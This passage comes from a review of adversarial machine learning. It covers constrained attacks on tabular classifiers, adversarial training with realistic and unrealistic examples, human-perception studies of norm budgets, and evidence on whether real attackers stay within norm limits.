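½‖δ‖₂² + Σ_j (λ_j ζ_j + ½ρ_j ζ_j²), where ζ_j = max(g_j(x + δ) − b_j, −λ_j/ρ_j).

While a constraint is broken, ζ_j is the size of the violation. The lower limit −λ_j/ρ_j stops the search from gaining anything by satisfying a constraint with far more room than it needs. The penalty weight ρ_j makes large violations expensive, and the multiplier λ_j adjusts as the search goes on:

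1. Start with δ = 0, every ρ_j at 1 and every λ_j close to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on δ that lowers the objective.
3. Add ρ_j ζ_j to each λ_j, which raises the multipliers of broken constraints.
4. At fixed intervals, multiply the penalty weights by a factor above 1. When searching for one perturbation that works on many records, CAP does this only for the constraints that are still broken.
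5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out, then return the most successful perturbation.

To see why the multipliers help, suppose one feature must rise by at least 1. With only the squared penalty, the best rise is ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 for ρ = 1, 0.9 for ρ = 9, and below 1 for every finite ρ. With a multiplier λ, the best rise is (λ + ρ)/(1 + ρ). If ρ stays at 1 and λ is updated after each full minimisation, the rise goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approaches 1. Nishad and colleagues kept the penalty weights at 1 throughout on three of their five datasets.

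### What constraints do to attack success

Simonetto and colleagues reported how often an attack found a valid record, how often it fooled the classifier, and how often it did both at once. The table shows their results for two neural networks. One classified loan applications, with 19 fixed features and 10 relations between features. The other detected traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), with 324 fixed features and 360 relations.

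| Data | Attack | Valid | Fools the classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then a solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Botnets | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnets | PGD, then a solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnets | C-PGD | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Botnets | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

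Plain PGD never produced a valid record. A solver that looked for a valid record near PGD's result sometimes found one, but the classifier then labelled it correctly. C-PGD failed on the botnet data, probably because the gradients of 360 penalties pointed in different directions. MoEvA2, which uses no gradients, starts with copies of the original, valid record, combines and mutates them, and keeps those that do best on error, perturbation size and constraint violation. Its success shows that the other attacks failed because of how they searched, not because the networks were robust.

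Constraints can still protect a classifier. MoEvA2 was tested against a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that detects Windows malware. For every file, it found a version that satisfied the constraints and a version that fooled the classifier, but it found one that did both for only 39.3% of files.

Nishad and colleagues later compared CAP and MoEvA2 on five datasets with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4. They counted an attack as successful only if the record was valid and fooled the classifier. In the longer runs, both attacks had more iterations, and MoEvA2 also kept ten times as many candidate records.

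| Data | PGD | MoEvA2 | CAP | MoEvA2, longer | CAP, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 69.4% | 56.6% |
| Network intrusions | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Medical devices | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Water treatment | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Water distribution | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% | 28.0% | 28.8% |

CAP was better in every short run, but in the longer runs it lost most of its lead and fell behind on the loans. Its lasting advantage is speed, at 0.33 seconds per step in the longer runs on loans, compared with 2.03 seconds for MoEvA2.

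Nishad and colleagues also looked for universal perturbations, where a single δ must work on many records. CAP's success rate on new records ranged from 2.9% on loans to 75.4% on medical devices, while the best competing method reached 0% and 35.1%. These attacks made normal records look anomalous, whereas an intruder wants anomalous records to look normal. The low rate on loans may also have little to do with constraints, because the classifier approved about 93% of the applications that the lender had rejected, which makes it hard for an attack to turn approvals into rejections.

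*FraudBench* separates the effect of valid records from that of fixed features. The next table shows the average number of valid records that changed a neural network's prediction under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The test sets contained about 26,800 loans and 11,800 online payments.

| Method | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Attack freely, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repair after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
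| Repair after each step, with fixed features | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

Discarding invalid records at the end made both models look almost perfectly robust. On the payment data, holding constant the features that a fraudster cannot change removed most of the successful attacks, so the model must have relied heavily on those features.

On the loan data, fixing features with a mask seems to have helped the attacker, though it could not help a perfect search. This is probably because the repair enforced only the instalment formula. Without the mask, about 2,830 records changed the prediction, but only 73% of them satisfied the other constraints. With the mask, nearly as many records changed the prediction and all of them were valid, probably because the attack could no longer alter the features in those constraints.

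### Does unrealistic training protect against realistic attacks?

A classifier robust to every perturbation in a norm ball would also resist every realistic attack inside that ball. Training on invalid records can therefore help, but it can fail if realistic attacks go outside the ball or if the attack used in training misses the perturbations that matter.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on network traffic, text and malware. The realistic attacks changed traffic while respecting its constraints, replaced words with synonyms, or edited malware files and checked in an isolated environment that they still worked. The unrealistic attacks used PGD on traffic and malware, and misspelled words in text. The table gives accuracy under the realistic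 attacks.

| Data | Ordinary training | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

None of the PGD examples in the botnet test satisfied the constraints, yet training on them worked as well as training on realistic ones. PGD was also faster, taking 0.12 seconds per example compared with 0.95 for the realistic attack. On malware, PGD training had almost no effect, and using four times as many examples did not help. Training on MoEvA2's examples, which satisfied all the written constraints, did not help either.

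Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the two kinds of perturbation were. In the botnet tests, the perturbations pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39. But direction cannot fully explain the difference, because the similarity for text was about 0.9 and the protection was only partial.

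The size of the perturbations probably mattered too. Relative to the distance to the nearest legitimate file, the realistic malware attack moved a file about 2,000 times as far as PGD did, so the training covered only a tiny part of the region it had to protect. PGD also attacked a substitute neural network, whereas the detector was a random forest. The failure may therefore come from small or badly aimed perturbations as much as from invalid ones. The perfect botnet scores also call for caution, because a detector that flagged all traffic would score 100% too, and Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates at the thresholds they used.

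Erdemir and colleagues got a different result with detectors of malicious PDF files, which they tested against an attack that adds, removes and swaps parts of the file. An ordinary network stopped 11.1% of the attacks. Training with a plain ℓ2 limit raised this to 87.4%, and training with the Mahalanobis distance, computed from legitimate files, raised it to 92.9%. The perturbations in both kinds of training had the same average ℓ2 size. Most of the protection therefore came from training with the plain ℓ2 limit, and the Mahalanobis distance added 5.5 points.

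More recent malware experiments support the pessimistic result. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training against PGD did not consistently protect detectors from an attack that alters the program while preserving its structure, and that training against that attack gave no protection from PGD.

### Written constraints and real ones

These results hold only if the written constraints match the real ones. If a constraint is missing, the attack can produce records that no real loan or program could have, and the measured success rate is too high. If a constraint is too strict, the attack misses changes that a real attacker could make, and the classifier looks safer than it is. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that relations between features were the type of constraint enforced least often,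 with 28 studies including them.

The list of constraints can vary even for one source of data. Simonetto and colleagues wrote ten relations for their loan data, while *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses six for a later version. For malware, feature values that satisfy every written constraint may still not correspond to any working file.

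Some researchers learn constraints from data when nobody has written them down. CaFA, an attack described in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), mines rules about which combinations of values cannot occur, then uses a logic solver to make altered records satisfy those rules. A mined rule may only reflect a gap in the data. If every loan in the sample runs for 36 or 60 months, the method could wrongly rule out a 48-month loan.

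For the two water systems, Nishad and colleagues used only a learned constraint. They looked for a vector c whose product with every normal record, x·c, is close to zero, and required altered records to keep x·c below its mean plus one standard deviation. On new data from the treatment plant, the average product was 0.0098 for normal records and 0.1687 for anomalous ones, so the vector captures something about normal operation.

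But this is a weak test of whether a record is physically possible. They suggest forming c by adding several vectors, each representing one relation. An attack that breaks one relation by +1 and another by −1 leaves the sum unchanged and passes. The constraint as stated also has no lower limit, so a record with a large negative product passes too. CAP's success rate of about 90% on the treatment plant therefore shows that it can satisfy this one inequality, not that the plant could produce such readings.

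Even accurate constraints would describe only altered versions of known attacks. Zaro let an attacker change 42 of 82 traffic features and repaired each altered record by clipping, rounding and reordering its minimum, mean and maximum values. With budgets of up to 0.2, four detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks. When Zaro left an entire attack family out of the training data, average detection of that family ranged from 76.2% for the best detector to 22.8% for the worst.

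## Evidence from human judgement and real attacks

Applying norm limits outside benchmarks relies on two assumptions. The first is that a small perturbation leaves an image looking the same to a person, so its correct label doesn't change. The second is that real attackers keep their changes small. Researchers have tested the first assumption in experiments with people, but the evidence on the second comes from a few records of deployed systems.

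### Does a small norm mean an unnoticed change?

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to choose the best of ten labels for each of 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead people too. For ℓ0, a member of the team manually edited handwritten digits. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the researchers ran gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a structural similarity score to keep each image similar to the original or make it less so. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

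| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two perturbations of the same size can therefore look very different to people. But the budgets for photographs were large by today's standards. An ℓ2 size of 6 is 12 times the standard CIFAR-10 budget, and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the standard. Sharif and colleagues concede that smaller changes might never fool people. They also measured whether people chose the right label, not whether they noticed a change, and a viewer may see odd speckles on a cat and still label it correctly.

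A large norm doesn't guarantee a visible change either. Sharif and colleagues show two slightly rotated and shifted photographs that look much like the originals but differ from them by an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.83, more than 30 times the standard budget. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred an altered image to the original; a rate of 50% suggests they couldn't tell the two apart. Raising the ℓ∞ size of an ordinary gradient attack to 0.34 lowered this rate from 49.7% to 33.2%. For attacks that changed colours or textures, the rate stayed above 40%, even with very large norms.

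Other experiments compared norms with human judgements of similarity. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the five images closest to a source image. On average, their choices differed from the ℓ1 ranking by more than one image. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no pixel norm it tested matched the point at which people begin to notice a difference. The ℓ3 norm came closest, but the results varied considerably.

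Choosing one budget is hard even for a single kind of image, as Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They worked with 2,000-pixel greyscale images of the ovals that voters fill in on ballots. No standard budgets existed for these images. Six election-security experts examined printed and scanned examples of attacks on four classifiers and, for each attack and classifier, chose a perturbation size they judged imperceptible.

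| Classifier attacked | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT (a transformer) | 4/255 to 8/255 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| ResNet-20 | 16/255 to 32/255 | 8 to 20 | 2 to 4 |
| VGG-16 | 8/255 to 32/255 | 4 to 20 | 2 to 4 |
| Linear SVM | 8/255 to 16/255 | 8 to 20 | 1 to 5 |
| Most common choice overall | 16/255 | 20 | 2 |

Under ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the ranges for CaiT and ResNet-20 do not overlap. The images and the norm were the same, so the difference probably comes from the pattern of the noise, which depends on the classifier under attack.

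Kamal and colleagues nevertheless used the most common choice as the imperceptible level for all four classifiers. No expert had chosen an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 level that high for CaiT, and 13 of the 24 choices for ℓ1 were below 20. They defend the most common values on the grounds that the averages were higher, but the ℓ1 average was 12.25.

The study cannot show how large the noise must be before voters notice it. The panel was small, and experts looking for noise may notice more than someone filling in a ballot. The sizes tested were also far apart, with none between 20 and 200 under ℓ1. Some recorded choices, such as an ℓ2 size of 4, were not among the sizes tested.

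A distance learned from data can follow human vision more closely. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that the visibility of a perturbation correlated well with LPIPS, a distance that compares an image network's internal responses to two images. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used barely visible perturbations to change which of two images such a metric ranked as closer to a third.

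### Changes that alter the true label

A perturbation within the budget can also change what an image shows without changing the classifier's output. The classifier is then wrong because it ignores a change that matters, although it can ignore some other features without harm.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. If a digit's pixels are all 0 or 1, no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5 can affect the output. But adding grey strokes with a value of 0.49 could make a 1 look like a 4. The first step erases the strokes, so the classifier still labels the image "1".

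In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens with classifiers built to resist attacks. Their method takes a handwritten digit, finds the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changes the digit to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

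Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new label. The labels were reliable, since everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The table shows how often the automatic method succeeded, and how often three classifiers matched the new human label on the successful images.

| Change | Success with people | Undefended classifier | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks (0.3) | Trained against ℓ2 attacks (2) |
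|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The undefended classifier agreed with people most often in every row. The fairest comparison is between its 33% and the 0% for the classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks, because only in that case were the changes within the budget used in training. But the ℓ∞ method produced only 21 successful images at 0.3, so the 33% represents seven images.

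Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, its answer was correct and no ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4 could change it. On the 100 digits altered automatically at this size, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

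These agreement rates mainly reflect how often the researchers changed the human label, which was 37% of the time with the automatic method and 88% by hand. A classifier that always kept its original answer would agree with people on about 63% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof is correct, but on the images whose human label changed, it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

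A norm can rank a meaningful change as smaller than a meaningless one. Fully changing 25 pixels of a 784-pixel digit can turn it into another digit, and this change has an ℓ2 size of 5. Changing every pixel by 0.2, up or down at random, has a size of 5.6 but leaves the digit readable. A classifier robust to changes of size 5.6 would keep the same label after the meaningful change, while robustness at any size below 5 would not guarantee the same label after the noise. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, similarly found that a digit can be closer to one from another class than to a noisy copy of itself under each of ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

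Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance without this problem would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would always place an image closer to images with the same label than to images with a different one, so anyone who had it could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal that a classifier ignores meaningful changes, because standard datasets contain few unusual images. In the digit collection, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made robust classifiers' labels match people's more often, but the classifiers trained for large ℓ∞ budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

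Evidence for photographs is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and work that used 32/255 to move CIFAR-10 images between classes. Both are above the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. These examples support keeping budgets small, but they don't show that changes within the standard budget alter the true label.

### Do real attackers stay within norm limits?

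Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Goodfellow, who helped to popularise ℓ∞ attacks, is one of the authors. They distinguish five limits on what an attacker may submit:

- an input that people cannot distinguish from a given original
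- a given original with any change that preserves its content
- any input that looks genuine
- any input that contains what the attacker needs, such as working malware
- any input at all

Only the first resembles a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues' main example of the second is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and tries to evade software that detects copies. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream to stay up and will put up with obvious changes. They report that such attacks happen in practice. Even a slight crop shifts the whole picture, which can produce a perturbation far above the usual limits.

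Malware raises a similar problem because its author must keep the program working but usually has no reason to keep the feature vector close to the original. Carlini (2021), who co-developed one of the best-known norm-based attacks, wrote of malware in slides on attacks against real systems that "Lp perturbations don't matter".

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Presenting the paper in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients.

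They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of the phishing pages they examined were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques known for decades.

A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector gave similar results. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the number of queries was a poor measure of human effort.

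These findings show that simple evasion works, but they are much weaker evidence that real attackers don't use gradient attacks. The phishing data come from one company and one month, and they include only pages the detector could not classify confidently. An attacker who aimed for a confident error, as fixed-budget attacks do, would not appear among them. The Incident Database cannot include attacks nobody noticed, and companies can choose which incidents to disclose. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

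Collections of real cases can also mislead in the other direction. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One problem it lists is that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it.

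More recent papers repeat the argument without adding much field evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see the model or query it freely. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues as evidence that real intruders do not use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes instead of computing gradients. It examines a detector in commercial use, but the researchers ran the attacks themselves.

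Whether attackers compute gradients is also separate from whether their changes are small. A spammer who guesses which three words to add makes a small change in ℓ0 without using a gradient, while a gradient attack can make very large changes. We can therefore learn little about norm limits from the phishing study, or about gradients from the boxing example.

### The case for norm limits

A norm ball is a precise set, so different research groups can test a classifier under the same conditions and compare their results. It also makes proofs possible, because a verifier can calculate the worst case over a set defined by a formula. Nobody can yet do this for a set such as "any video that is still worth watching". Goodfellow describes norms as convenient to implement and to study mathematically.

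Failure under a norm limit can also show that a classifier is vulnerable to wider threats. The pirate in the boxing example can make any change that viewers tolerate, including one too small to see. If such a change defeats the detector, the detector is not robust against the pirate, even if the pirate would choose another method. Jacobsen and colleagues, who criticise norm-based robustness, still call it "a useful benchmark task".

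This argument assumes that the wider threat includes the perturbation that caused the error. The assumption is reasonable for invisible changes to images but often false for other data. In the earlier botnet tests, for example, all of PGD's errors came from invalid records, so they were not evidence of a real weakness.

Apruzzese and colleagues object that attackers tend to choose the cheapest method that works, so a company with limited resources may gain more from blocking old phishing tricks than from resisting worst-case perturbations. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because these attackers are more common.

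Norm limits fit best when each change disadvantages the attacker. For this reason, Gilmer and colleagues exempt from their criticism an earlier study of spam that gave a realistic justification for its ℓ0 limit.
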